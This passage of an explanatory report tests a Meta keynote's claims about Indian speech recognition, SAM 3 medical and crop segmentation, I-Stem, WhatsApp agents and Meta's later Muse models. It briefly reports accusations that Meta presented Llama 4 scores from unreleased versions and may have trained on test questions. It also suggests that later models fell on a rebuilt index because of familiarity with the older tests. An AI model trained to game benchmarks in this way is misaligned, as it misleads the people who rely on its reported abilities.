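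The people behind the test were not entirely neutral. Mitesh Khapra, one of its authors, co-founded AI4Bharat, and IndicConformer produced the first drafts of the reference transcripts in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. Human annotators corrected those drafts in several rounds, but traces of the model's output may have remained and raised its score. That cannot explain the gap in Tamil, where a version of OpenAI's Whisper produced the drafts, or why Sarvam and Google lead.

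A more likely explanation is the training data. The public sources that Keren and colleagues list do not include IndicVoices, a large Indian collection that covers all 22 official languages. A system can also score better on a test because it trained on similar recordings. Bhogale and colleagues warn that this can happen with FLEURS, a public set of recordings on which Meta reported good results. One of Meta's own experiments supports their warning. A smaller model had a character error rate of 12.0% on FLEURS when its training included recordings from that set, and 21.0% when it did not. None of this explains why the results for Odia were so poor.

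Indian systems can do badly too. In the clinical recordings of *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), the word error rate in Hindi was 44.4% for Omnilingual and 39.0% for Sarvam, but 18.5% for another system. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) reports a rate of 64.8% for AI4Bharat on farming speech in Odia, roughly five times IndicConformer's rate on the phone calls. A hospital or farm helpline would need to test a system on its own recordings before relying on it.

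### Accents, noise and mixed speech

Speech recognition accuracy varies widely with where a speaker lives. Bhogale and colleagues averaged the word error rates of four systems by district and found a range from about 4% in Nainital, in the Hindi-speaking north, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Error rates were highest for migrants, reaching 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu.

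A Hindi speech model can do much worse on languages closely related to Hindi. *Dialect Matters* (2026) tested an older Hindi model on spontaneous speech. The model got 50% of words wrong in Hindi but 77% in Awadhi and Haryanvi, which the paper calls "related but unseen languages".

Poor sound adds errors. Gemini 3 Pro's word error rate rose from 13.4% on the clearest quarter of the Voice of India recordings to 23.4% on the worst. Keren and colleagues found that Meta's model held up well on its own test recordings, with average character error rates of 10% or less for all but the noisiest 1%. Background voices are harder to filter out than traffic or wind because a system may transcribe them too. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), a test of Hindi recognition, reported that background speech was particularly challenging.

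The same benchmark tested systems on Hindi sentences containing English words, which millions of people speak every day. Google's Chirp 3 substituted the wrong word for 10.2% of the Hindi words and 12.8% of the English ones. For Shrutam, a Hindi system, the figures were 12.8% and 28.3%. Josh Talks also found that ElevenLabs' system had replaced the English word "hygiene" in a Hindi sentence with the Korean word for "environment". The overall scores for Meta's model do not show whether it handles mixed speech better or worse than these systems.

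### India's smaller languages

Omnilingual ought to help most with languages beyond the 22 official ones, which are all that IndicConformer and Sarvam's system officially cover. Its main Indian rival there is SraVaani, which Pulikodan and colleagues built at the Indian Institute of Science for 65 languages and dialects. They reported a median word error rate of about 51% across 32 smaller ones. The rate was 9.5% for Garo, from the north-east, and 25.3% for Mizo, but 93.9% for Nyishi, which makes the transcript useless.

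Pulikodan and colleagues write that no competing system exists for 44 of their languages. This is wrong for at least some of them, because the list for Meta's Omnilingual includes Awadhi, Chhattisgarhi, Garhwali, Garo and Halbi. Pulikodan and colleagues did not test Meta's model, and Keren and colleagues give no separate scores for these languages, so it is unclear which system would serve a Halbi speaker better. Official coverage can also differ from how people write, since Meta lists Garo in the Bengali script, while Garo speakers in the Indian state of Meghalaya use Latin letters.

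Neither the SraVaani nor the Voice of India comparison includes Bhashini, the Indian government's language platform, as a separate system. That is unfortunate, because Bhashini is the obvious Indian alternative for a public service considering American technology.

### Reels, glasses and AIKosh

In Digital Watch's transcript, Wang doesn't name the languages that Reels translation supports, give an accuracy figure, or say whether the feature uses Omnilingual, so the poor Tamil score above can't be assumed to apply to Tamil Reels. Translating a recorded video is easier than translating a conversation because the system can process the whole clip before anyone watches it. But Reels often have music, slang and mixed languages, and a mistranslation goes out under the creator's name. The feature could also work very differently for Hindi speakers than for Santali speakers.

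Wang did not list any Indian languages for translation in glasses. Meta's largest Omnilingual model needs about 17 gigabytes of graphics memory and takes nearly three seconds to transcribe 30 seconds of speech on a data-centre chip, so glasses would have to send the sound elsewhere for processing. The smallest model needs only about two gigabytes, but its character error rate on FLEURS recordings in 81 languages was 11.8%, compared with 5.6% for the largest. Someone wearing the glasses in a market in Chennai would need good accuracy, a reliable connection and a way to separate one voice from the crowd.

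The AIKosh datasets are even harder to judge. Wang said they would help people build models that "deeply understand Indian languages and context", but he did not name the ten languages, say whether the data was text or speech, or give its size or licence. The licence determines whether a startup may use the data in a product. Meta's commissioned Omnilingual recordings have a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows commercial use with credit, but Wang did not link the AIKosh datasets to that collection.

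Ten languages make up fewer than half of India's official languages. If they are the ten largest, Meta may also be adding to data that developers already have. Pulikodan and colleagues gathered more than 1,000 hours of transcribed speech in each of 12 Indian languages from public sources, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Good text or conversation data could still be valuable in those languages, but the shortage of speech recognition data is in others. In the same collection, 24 languages and dialects had less than one hour each.

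### Voice translation for every spoken language

Wang's boldest claim about language was his forecast of real-time voice translation for every spoken language "in a few years". The world has more than 7,000 languages, and the three technologies differ in how close they are to covering them all.

Meta's speech recognition model covers more than 1,600 languages. It reached a character error rate of 10% or less in 1,237 of them, which is under a fifth of the world's languages, and many of those results come from clear readings of religious texts.

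Translation is further behind. Keren and colleagues adapted their model to translate speech in 101 languages into English text. It averaged 20.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. SeamlessM4T, an earlier Meta system built for translation, scored 21.4. Both scores are for translation into English, but a Tamil speaker and a Santali speaker need translation between their own two languages. Matching sentences for such language pairs are scarce, and systems often have to translate through English, which adds another chance of error.

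Speech synthesis covers more languages than translation does. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1000 Languages* reports synthesis models for 1,107 languages. But synthesized speech is of little use if the system has transcribed the speaker incorrectly or cannot translate the sentence.

Covering "every" language is the hardest part. Keren and colleagues included only languages with an established writing system, and they note that a reference database lacks enough information about the scripts of 2,586 languages. Some of these have a script that the database missed, but others have none in regular use. A system that translates through text cannot serve an unwritten language. It would need to translate speech directly into speech, and most of the recordings needed to train it do not exist. "Real-time" translation is also difficult because Hindi usually puts the verb at the end of the sentence,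 so a system translating into English often has to wait for the verb or guess it.

Wang has some grounds for optimism. Meta's previous recognition system covered 1,107 languages, and the few-example method offers a way to add others without collecting hundreds of hours of speech. In India's largest languages, the best systems already recognise ordinary phone conversations well enough that usable live translation seems quite likely within a few years. Live translation for Nyishi would first require many more hours of transcribed speech.

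## What do the other Indian uses that Wang cited show?

To show that he was not being vague, Wang also cited tumour outlines, leaf outlines, tools for people with disabilities, WhatsApp agents and AI-made advertisements. He said OncoSeg and AgriPoint both rely on the technology in SAM 3.

### How SAM 3 outlines an object

Segmentation means deciding which pixels in an image belong to a particular object. The result is called a mask. With the first two versions of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a user clicked on an object or drew a box around it, and the model returned one mask. SAM 3, which Meta Superintelligence Labs released in November 2025, also accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for each match.

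*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. An encoder turns the picture and the phrase into lists of numbers, and another component combines them. The model then proposes a number of possible objects, each with a box, a mask and a score for how well it matches the phrase. A separate part of the model estimates the chance that the object is in the picture, and the final score is the match score multiplied by that chance. If the model gives a 90% chance that there is a school bus somewhere and an 80% chance that a particular yellow shape is one, the shape scores 0.72. If it gives only a 10% chance that the picture contains a bus, the same shape scores 0.08. Separating the two tasks helps because the whole scene is a good guide to whether a bus is present, while drawing its edges depends on local detail.

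For video, a tracker carries each mask from one frame to the next. This is useful in medicine because software can treat the slices of a body scan like video frames.

Meta built the training data in repeated rounds. In each round, the current model generated masks, checkers accepted or rejected them, and people corrected the failures. Meta then trained versions of its Llama model to do much of the checking, which roughly doubled the pace. This produced 5.2 million carefully labelled images with 52 million masks, plus 1.4 billion masks that AI labelled without human help. Wang said that SAM 3 had trained on "billions of natural images", a phrase that also appears on OncoSeg's web page. That is far more than the 5.2 million labelled images. The figure may refer to the encoder's earlier training, or somebody may have confused masks with images.

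On a broad test of everyday concepts, SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100, against an estimated 72.8 for people. It is much weaker on specialised pictures, with an average precision of 15.2 out of 100 on a collection of 100 unusual image sets. This rose to 36.5 after further training on ten examples. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that the model has trouble with medical terms without further training.

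### From photographs to scans

*MedSAM3* (2025) tested SAM 3 on medical images without any extra training and found "highly uneven performance". The model did fairly well on one set of eye images but almost completely failed on images of cell nuclei and of blood vessels in the retina. So a hospital can't rely on SAM 3 to find tumours from a text prompt without training it further.

*Onco-Seg* explains how Ashish Makani, Anurag Agrawal and Anjali Agrawal adapted SAM 3. Makani and Anurag Agrawal work at Ashoka University's Koita Centre for Digital Health, and Anjali Agrawal works at the company Teleradsol. They first had to make scans resemble the pictures that SAM 3 accepts. A CT scanner records how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, so their software rescales those values to the range of an ordinary image. A brain MRI can consist of four kinds of image, but SAM 3 takes only three channels (red,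 green and blue in a photograph), so the software drops one kind.

They then trained the model with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A neural network keeps most of its parameters in large tables. LoRA leaves each original table W as it is and adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. Makani and colleagues used a rank of 16, so B would have 1,000 rows and 16 columns, and A would have 16 rows and 1,000 columns. Training would adjust 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Across all of SAM 3, they trained about 42 million parameters, or 5% of the total, on 98,154 cases from 35 datasets. They needed only four rented RTX 4090 graphics cards, a type that people also buy for gaming. A university group can afford that, but not the training of SAM 3 from scratch.

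### How accurate is OncoSeg?

Makani and colleagues report accuracy as a Dice score, which measures how far the model's mask and an expert's mask overlap. If A is the set of pixels in one mask and B the set in the other, then

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose a radiologist marks 100 pixels as tumour and the model marks 80, of which 60 are inside the radiologist's outline. The Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80), or 0.67. The model has missed 40% of the tumour, and a quarter of what it marked is healthy tissue.

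The team tested OncoSeg on 12 public datasets.

| What the model outlines | Type of image | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Ultrasound | 0.752 |
| Bowel polyps (two datasets) | Endoscopy | 0.714 on both |
| Skin lesions | Magnified skin photographs | 0.680 |
| Liver (two datasets) | CT | 0.641 and 0.621 |
| Prostate | MRI | 0.495 |
| Colon cancer | CT | 0.330 |
| 13 abdominal organs | CT | 0.303 |
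| Lung nodules | CT | 0.264 |
| Pancreas | CT | 0.239 |
| Tumours in whole-body scans | PET-CT | 0.215 |

The two polyp datasets have identical scores to three decimal places, probably because they contain the same pictures. Individual scores also vary widely around the averages. The standard deviation for polyps is 0.32, so the model must outline some of them almost perfectly and miss others almost entirely. In breast ultrasound it scored 0.807 on benign tumours but 0.638 on malignant ones, which have more irregular edges and matter most to a cancer doctor.

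*Onco-Seg*, the project's web page, calls a score above 0.65 "suitable for clinical decision support". OncoSeg exceeds that score on ultrasound, endoscopy and skin photographs but falls short on every CT and MRI dataset. Yet Wang said that it could help radiation oncology teams, who plan treatment mainly from CT. One of their longest jobs is outlining the healthy organs that the beam should avoid. On the closest test to that job, which covers 13 abdominal organs, OncoSeg scored 0.303. Unfamiliar data doesn't explain all of the low scores, because the colon and pancreas scans come from a collection that also supplied training data.

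The 12 tests do not include the brain tumours that Wang mentioned, but the preprint gives scores for them from the training run. After 30 rounds, the model scored 0.85 for the whole tumour region, higher than any score in the table, but only 0.38 for the tumour's core.

Some of these targets are difficult for any system. *Segment Any Tumour* (2025) describes SAT3D, a model trained from scratch on three-dimensional tumour scans. According to the medical imaging blog PYCAD, it averages 0.672, almost the same as the 0.676 of nnU-Net, a standard tool that researchers train separately for each task. The test sets differ from OncoSeg's, so these scores don't give a fair ranking of the models. But Makani and colleagues make a similar comparison, giving nnU-Net about 0.70 on one of the liver datasets where OncoSeg scored 0.641. They see OncoSeg's advantage as covering many kinds of scan with one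 model, which could be convenient for a small hospital if the accuracy improved.

### Seconds against hours

Wang's comparison of "hours" with "seconds" mixes two different tasks. The "hours" come from planning radiotherapy, for which doctors spend two to four hours per patient drawing more than 30 organs, according to the project's page. The "seconds" come from outlining a single structure, where a radiologist clicks on a suspected tumour and the mask appears in less than half a second. Outlining one organ by hand takes several minutes, according to the same page. For the full set of organs, Makani and colleagues report a computing time of two to five minutes.

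Two to five minutes would still be a huge improvement on two to four hours if the outlines were right. But according to the preprint, a doctor must review and edit every outline before clinical use, which could take up most of the total time. Suppose that outlining 30 organs by hand takes three hours, or six minutes each. The software needs five minutes, and the doctor spends one minute checking each organ. If ten outlines need to be redrawn by hand, the total is 95 minutes, a saving of just under half. If 20 do, the total is 155 minutes, and the saving falls to 14%. The second case seems more realistic, given the average score of 0.303.

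The project's web page advertises "80-90% time savings" but gives no measurement to support the figure. The preprint states more cautiously that any gain depends on accuracy and on how well the tool fits a clinic's routine. A proper test would time doctors doing the whole job with and without OncoSeg and compare the final plans.

OncoSeg was also a long way from routine use when Wang spoke. The preprint describes it as a research tool "not cleared for clinical use", and says that hospitals would first need ethical approval, trials on new patients and possibly a regulator's clearance. It performs worse on tumours under 10 millimetres across. The team released a free plug-in that lets other researchers try the model by clicking or drawing a box, but it couldn't yet take text prompts, the main new feature of SAM 3. This is respectable for an early academic project, and the team is open about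 most of its limits, but Wang didn't mention them.

### AgriPoint and crop health

Wang gave AgriPoint only half a sentence and didn't say which crops it covered, how many farmers used it or how accurate it was. No published test or company account of the tool has surfaced. Both transcripts have "AgriPoint", but both also mistranscribe AIKosh as "AI Coach", so Wang may have said "Agerpoint". Agerpoint's *Reshaping how field data is captured, analyzed and managed* advertises a phone app that makes digital models of crops and trees and helps to assess plant health. The company's listed clients include Bayer, Mars and the US Department of Agriculture, so if Wang meant Agerpoint, the example may not be Indian.

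The idea is plausible. Outlining a leaf makes it easier to assess the leaf's health, although the outline alone does not show whether it is healthy. If a leaf covers 10,000 pixels and a second program classifies 1,200 of them as brown, 12% of the leaf is discoloured. A farmer could track that figure from week to week, but someone would still have to find out whether the cause was a fungus, a lack of nitrogen or too little water.

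Other researchers' results suggest that crops, like scans, need their own training data. *SYNTOM-SAM3* measured how well SAM 3 outlined tomatoes by dividing the area shared by SAM 3's outline and the correct one by the total area the two covered. (This measure is stricter than Dice, and the radiologist's example above would score 0.5.) Across three sets of real photographs, SAM 3 averaged 0.53 without extra training and 0.66 after training on computer-generated tomato plants. Diseased patches are harder to outline than whole fruit. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *EMSAM* that the original SAM performs poorly on plant disease, where the edges of a spot are often blurred.

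At least some Indian research addresses the question. In *Evaluating SAM3 and Conventional Image Processing Method for Potato Canopy Cover Estimation*, Maurya and Pathak (2026) compared SAM 3 with older methods at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur to measure how much of the ground potato leaves cover, which is a sign of the crop's health. Their study would have been an easier example to check than AgriPoint.

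Wang called it "the beauty of general-purpose models" that one technology can handle both tumours and leaves. Both uses can start from the same model, but someone has to collect tumour scans or tomato pictures and train the model on them, which produces a specialised version for each use.

### I-Stem and the 20 million

I-Stem has much more of a track record. Its tools turn documents, audio and video into forms that people with visual or hearing impairments can use. GSMA's *I-Stem*, a profile by the mobile operators' trade association, reports just over 31,000 app users, nearly 9,000 of them women. In 2024 I-Stem received money to build the voice interface Wang described, which works in local languages through WhatsApp and automated phone calls. It could reach people in small towns who would never install a special app.

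GSMA has given I-Stem two grants, so it is not a neutral source, and its profile counts users but doesn't include how many finished a course or found a job. The 31,000 are only about 0.15% of the 20 million people Wang mentioned, though the 31,000 excludes anyone who uses the service only by WhatsApp or phone.

Wang rightly presented I-Stem as the work of "world-class developers" in India, but he didn't mention that Meta had helped to pay for it. The/Nudge Institute, an Indian non-profit that runs a grant programme for Meta, lists the I-Stem foundation among nine organisations that received between 4 million and 15 million rupees each (roughly $45,000 to $175,000). According to The/Nudge Institute's *Pragati*, only non-profits could apply, they could not use the resulting product commercially, and they had to begin full deployment by mid-July 2025. Meta's money arrived late in I-Stem's history.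 The organisation already had a web portal when GSMA first funded it in 2021, and UNDP's *I-Stem* names UNICEF's innovation fund and a Microsoft programme among its partners.

It is also unclear which Meta model I-Stem uses, if any, because neither Wang nor GSMA names one. A version of Llama is a reasonable guess, since the grant programme favours open-source AI. Until the model is known, I-Stem is better evidence of Meta's philanthropy than of its technology.

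Wang said that more than 20 million people were "locked out of education, jobs, and digital services". To support that claim he would have needed a count of people who are excluded, but he seems to have used a total for everyone with a disability, many of whom study, work and own phones. As a total, the figure is about right and probably low. India's 2011 census counted about 26.8 million people with disabilities, and other definitions give far larger numbers. *Voice-led accessibility in 11 Indian languages*, a Sarvam AI product page, puts the visually impaired alone at 62 million, including 8 million who are blind.

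### WhatsApp agents and advertisements

The two business examples are Meta's own products. A WhatsApp business agent answers customers' messages for a shop. The owner supplies prices, opening hours, delivery rules and perhaps a catalogue, and the software puts the relevant parts into a language model's context when a question comes in. For example, a sari shop in Surat might get a message at eleven at night asking whether a blue sari can reach Pune by Friday. The software looks up the stock and delivery times, and the model writes a reply in the customer's language. If the agent can't answer, it should pass the conversation to the owner.

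Ten minutes is a believable setup time, because the owner writes instructions and doesn't train a model. But setup time doesn't measure the quality of the answers. If the delivery times in the instructions are out of date, the agent will promise a sari sooner than the shop can deliver it. More useful measures would be how many questions the agent answers correctly, how often the owner has to step in, and whether sales rise. Wang gave none of these in the keynote, nor did he say how many Indian firms had an agent. He mentioned tens of millions of small businesses at the round table, but that figure could include shops that use WhatsApp without AI.

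AI advertising tools use a generative model to write several versions of an advertisement's text and to make or alter its pictures, for example by placing a product photograph against a new background. Meta's delivery system then shows the versions to different people and moves spending towards those that get the best response. A small shop gains most from the generative model, since it can rarely pay a designer for five versions of one advertisement.

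Wang said that these tools let firms reach customers "way more efficiently", which should mean a lower cost per customer. If a shop spends 1,000 rupees on advertisements and gets 20 orders, it spends 50 rupees per order. If AI-made advertisements bring 25 orders for the same money, the cost falls to 40 rupees. But the extra orders could come from a festival or a price cut, and some customers would have bought without seeing any advertisement. A fair test would randomly assign customers to see the AI-made version, the old version or neither, and compare their purchases. Wang offered no such result, for India or anywhere else. A shop owner deciding what to spend would want an independent one, since Wang's company sells the advertisements.

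### Open tools and personal assistants

OncoSeg is the best evidence in the speech for the value of open weights. LoRA changes a model's internal calculations, so Makani and colleagues needed SAM 3's parameters, and they thanked Meta's team for "making a conscious choice to embrace open source". With their own copy, they can continue even if Meta loses interest in medicine, and a hospital could run the adapted model on its own computers without sending patients' scans to Meta. This independence matters a good deal to a country worried about depending on American technology, even while the accuracy is poor.

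OncoSeg is far from personal superintelligence, though. It does one narrow task and has no memory of its user. A doctor can compare the outline it produces with the scan, but no expert could define a good health plan or a good friendship as precisely.

I-Stem and the WhatsApp agents come closer to personal superintelligence. I-Stem's career guidance takes a person's disability into account, which is a modest form of personalization. A WhatsApp agent follows instructions and uses information it has been given, much as Wang's event planner would, but it does so for the shop. A customer who asks which sari is the best value is talking to the seller's agent, and might want an agent of their own. Whether Meta could build a good one depended on the models Wang was about to release. The first of them, Muse Spark, came without the open weights that had made OncoSeg possible.

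## Which models and products followed, and did they match the promise?

In a few sentences in Delhi, Wang said that Meta's first models would arrive in "the next couple of months" and be "good", that Meta would integrate them deeply with its products, and that it would be "pushing the frontier" as the year went on. "Good" and "deeply" are so vague that Meta could hardly fail to meet them, so the release date and the frontier claim are more useful tests.

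Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, took Wang aside "many times" at an executive gathering at the end of 2025. Wang recalled her warning that the coming model "has to be good" and that "if it's good, it's all good," but that if it was bad, the financial results would be very bad too. Meta now expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the $72.2 billion of 2025.

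Muse Spark came out on 8 April, 48 days after the speech, so Wang kept the promise about timing. The promise was fairly safe, because Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods before the release and the model was probably well advanced by the time he spoke.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Weights | Index score at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | 52 |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | 53 |
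| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed until October | 57 |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open | – |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 61 |
| 8 September | Muse, the personal agent | – | – |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed | 56 (Full) |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open, with commercial limits | – |
| 9 November | Muse Ember | Closed | 36 |

The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs models through a set of tests and combines the results into an "Intelligence Index". The firm changes the tests as models improve, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models scored at about the same time. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 in September. The model had not become worse by November, but its score on the new version of the index was 37, according to a figure from Meta that TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) repeats. The smaller Muse Ember model scored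 36.

### How Muse Spark works

Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design", a first step before it trained larger models in the same way. Meta says the new methods reach the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its earlier open-weight model, with less than a tenth of the computing power. It calculated this by training a series of small models, fitting a curve that relates computing power to performance, and using the curve to find how much computing power each method needs to reach a given level.

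The model takes in text and images and produces text. It can also locate objects in an image, which makes some of Meta's demonstrations possible. In one, a pescatarian with high cholesterol photographs some food, and the model puts green dots on what to eat and red dots on what to avoid. In another, it compares two partners' yoga poses and explains how to correct them. Both are close to the health plan Wang had described in Delhi.

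Muse Spark was also Meta's first reasoning model, which means that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Longer reasoning usually gives better answers, but it costs money and keeps the user waiting. Meta therefore trained the model to be correct while penalising it for the time it spent thinking. In its simplest form, such a reward looks like this:

reward = correctness − λ × length of reasoning

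Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one 0, and the penalty λ is 0.01 per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A correct answer scores 0.8 after 20,000 tokens and 0.95 after 5,000, so shorter reasoning scores higher as long as the answer stays correct. On some mathematics problems, Meta saw the model improve by thinking for longer, then compress its reasoning sharply, then lengthen it again and improve further.

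The resulting model used relatively few tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) counted 58 million output tokens for the whole index, against 120 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Using fewer tokens helps keep running costs down, which matters to a company that wants to offer a free assistant to billions of people.

Meta added a "Contemplating" mode for harder questions, in which several agents work on the same problem at once. Four agents that each think for a minute use as much computing power as one agent that thinks for four, but the user waits only a little over a minute. If each agent independently had a 40% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of four succeeded would be 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). The real gain is smaller, because agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes and the system still has to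 identify the right answer. Meta reported 58% for this mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% for the model without it.

### Was the first model good?

Meta's own scores needed checking because the company had published Llama 4 results from specialised, unreleased versions, while the version most people could use performed worse (Kahn, 2026). At the time, one of Meta's AI executives flatly denied a more serious accusation, that the company had trained Llama 4 on the test questions (Fortune, 2026).

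This time the independent results were good. Muse Spark scored 52, placing fourth behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 when it came out, though some of the gap is because Maverick did not reason before answering. Artificial Analysis ranked Muse Spark second at understanding images among the models it had tested. On HealthBench Hard, a difficult set of health questions, Muse Spark scored 42.8%, which Kahn reports was higher than any rival's score. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the training data.

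It was weaker at carrying out tasks. Artificial Analysis compares models' work on realistic jobs in pairs and turns the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Muse Spark had a rating of 1427 and GPT-5.4 had 1676. On the usual Elo scale, the weaker side's chance of winning a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

which for a gap of 249 points is about 19%. So Muse Spark's work would have been the better of the two about one time in five. Of Wang's examples, the model was ready to give advice on diet and sleep in April, but not to organise an event.

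Most of the later work on the Spark series went into closing this gap. When version 1.1 came out, Zuckerberg said the focus was on agents and on models that handle images as well as text, "at very low cost". Artificial Analysis had by then replaced the jobs test with a new version, on which 1.1 scored 1371 in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked version 1.2 fifth among all models in August, with 1631. Version 1.3 reached 1709 in September, less than two months after 1.1. With a 338-point lead, 1.3 would beat 1.1 in about seven out of eight comparisons.

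The models also guessed less often when they lacked an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured how often each model guessed when it couldn't answer a question correctly. The rate fell by 35 percentage points between the first Muse Spark and version 1.1, to 38%, and then to 28% with version 1.2. This matters more for a personal assistant than an extra point or two of general knowledge, because an assistant with no information on whether a guest is allergic to nuts should ask rather than guess.

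### Did Meta push the frontier?

Wang promised to push "the frontier", which in AI usually means the most capable models of the moment. Keeping that promise would require models better than those, not just equal to them.

By mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted Meta among four companies that had come within fewer than ten points of first place. *Muse Spark 1.3: Meta reaches the frontier* (2026), its September review of the next version, reported that a preview for Meta's partners scored 62. Only Anthropic's models scored higher, led by Claude Fable 5.1 with 66. The preview also took first place on a test in which an agent handles requests in a simulated bank, with a success rate of 52%. An agent that fails almost half of its tasks would not give many people more free time.

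Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full came next. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta uses almost the same words as Wang's speech to say that it had gone from rebuilding its technology to "pushing the frontier" in fourteen months. This claim had some support at first. In *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, Chen (2026) gives Wonder Full an index score of 56, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

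Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index. Opus 5.5 still led with 58, and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Wonder Full was among the models tested, so it can't have scored more than 50. Meta's best model had been two points behind the leader and was now at least eight behind, although the model itself hadn't changed.

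One possible reason is that 60% of the new index uses private questions or private answers, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for, even by accident. If Meta's models had done well partly because they were familiar with the older tests, they would fall back like this. Another possible reason is that the new index measures different skills. It dropped the jobs test on which the Spark series had improved so much, and gave a combined 30% of the total to two new tests, one of professional coding and one of scientific research tasks. Meta's models may be weaker at those.

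Meta offers some evidence against the first explanation. It compared Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that later training had targeted and tasks it had not, and found that Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than Spark's results would have predicted. That is encouraging, but it compares only two Meta models, and rivals' models may generalize even better.

The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44 in November, which was 14 points below Opus 5.5's leading score of 58 on the new index in October. That gap is larger than the eight points between Muse Wonder and Muse Ember, Meta's smallest Muse model.

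Meta did lead in two narrower respects. Wonder Full had the best result in October on GDP.pdf, one of the index's tests of knowledge work, where it passed 33% of the tasks. That test counts for only 5% of the index, so it added less than two points to the total. Meta also led on price. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts Ember's cost at $0.14 per task, against $0.41 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the same score. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) says that no model scores higher for less. This is a kind of frontier, in performance for the price, and it may matter more than the top score to a company that wants to serve billions of people, but few people in Delhi would have thought Wang was talking about price.

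Meta reached the frontier in September and came close to the top in October, and both were remarkable after Llama 4. Wang had said Meta would push the frontier of general ability, but it did not.

### Into the apps and glasses

The promise of integration is easier to defend. For its first three months, Muse Spark was available almost only in Meta's own products, and outside companies could get only a private preview. It ran the Meta AI assistant in its app and on the web from the first day, and Artificial Analysis noted that Meta had already started to build it into Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Kahn reported that it was due to reach WhatsApp, Messenger and the Ray-Ban glasses within weeks.

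Putting a better model behind an existing chat window improves the answers, but the user still has to open the window and ask. Integration is deeper when the assistant uses something only Meta has, as Meta's shopping assistant does when it draws on the creators a person follows. Glasses need a model that understands pictures and answers quickly. Muse Spark did both well, so it suited them better than a larger, slower model would have.

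By the autumn, Meta's mass products had fallen behind its best models. Only subscribers to Muse Code, the company's tool for programmers, could use Muse Wonder Full. Developers could use the ordinary Muse Wonder for $4 per million input tokens. Meta said Wonder would "soon" come to its personal agent, but for subscribers first. Everyone else would later get specialised models that Meta would develop with Wonder's help.

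Cost probably explains most of this. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task on the index, about fifty times as much as Ember. If ten million people each gave an agent one such task a week, Wonder would cost $3.6 billion a year at those prices and Ember $73 million. The real figures would be lower, because Meta does not pay its own list prices and booking a restaurant is easier than most of the index's tasks, but the ratio would still matter. Ember may also be good enough for many errands. On AutomationBench-AA, another of the index's tests of knowledge work, it scored 68.1%, level with Wonder.

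According to TrustList, Meta says Ember is the first model it trained using Muse Wonder Full. In this kind of training, the large model usually writes answers or worked solutions and a small one learns to imitate them. This is a plausible way to bring some frontier capabilities to people who pay nothing, but it also means the free "personal superintelligence" will normally be a generation or a size behind the one subscribers get.

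### The Muse agent

The product closest to what Wang described is Muse, which Meta launched for adults in the United States on 8 September. Meta describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas", which is very similar to Wang's definition in Delhi. Muse is a standalone app and free to download.

Agents of this kind work in a loop, as in the example of the dinner in Pune. The model picks a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. When the agent uses a website, the software sends the model the page's text or a picture of the page. The model replies with an instruction, such as to click on the nine o'clock appointment with a physiotherapist. The software clicks and sends back the new page. This continues until the task is finished or the agent needs the user.

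In Muse Wonder, Meta calls its version of stored memory "Active Memory" and stresses that the model should recognise when something from an earlier conversation has become relevant. With a companion feature, "Active Focus", the model keeps trying when something blocks it, asks when a request is unclear and checks with the user before it does anything important.

Deciding what counts as important is one of the harder problems in designing such an agent. An agent that asks before every click saves the user little work, but one that never asks can make mistakes that cost money or embarrass the user. A sensible compromise is to ask before steps that are hard to undo. In a twenty-step task, these might be writing to the venues, paying the deposit and sending the invitations. If the agent gets each of the other seventeen steps right 98% of the time, there is a 29% chance of at least one mistake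 among them, but most of those mistakes will be easy to correct. Asking for approval protects against the mistakes that are hard to undo, provided that the user reads each request before approving it.

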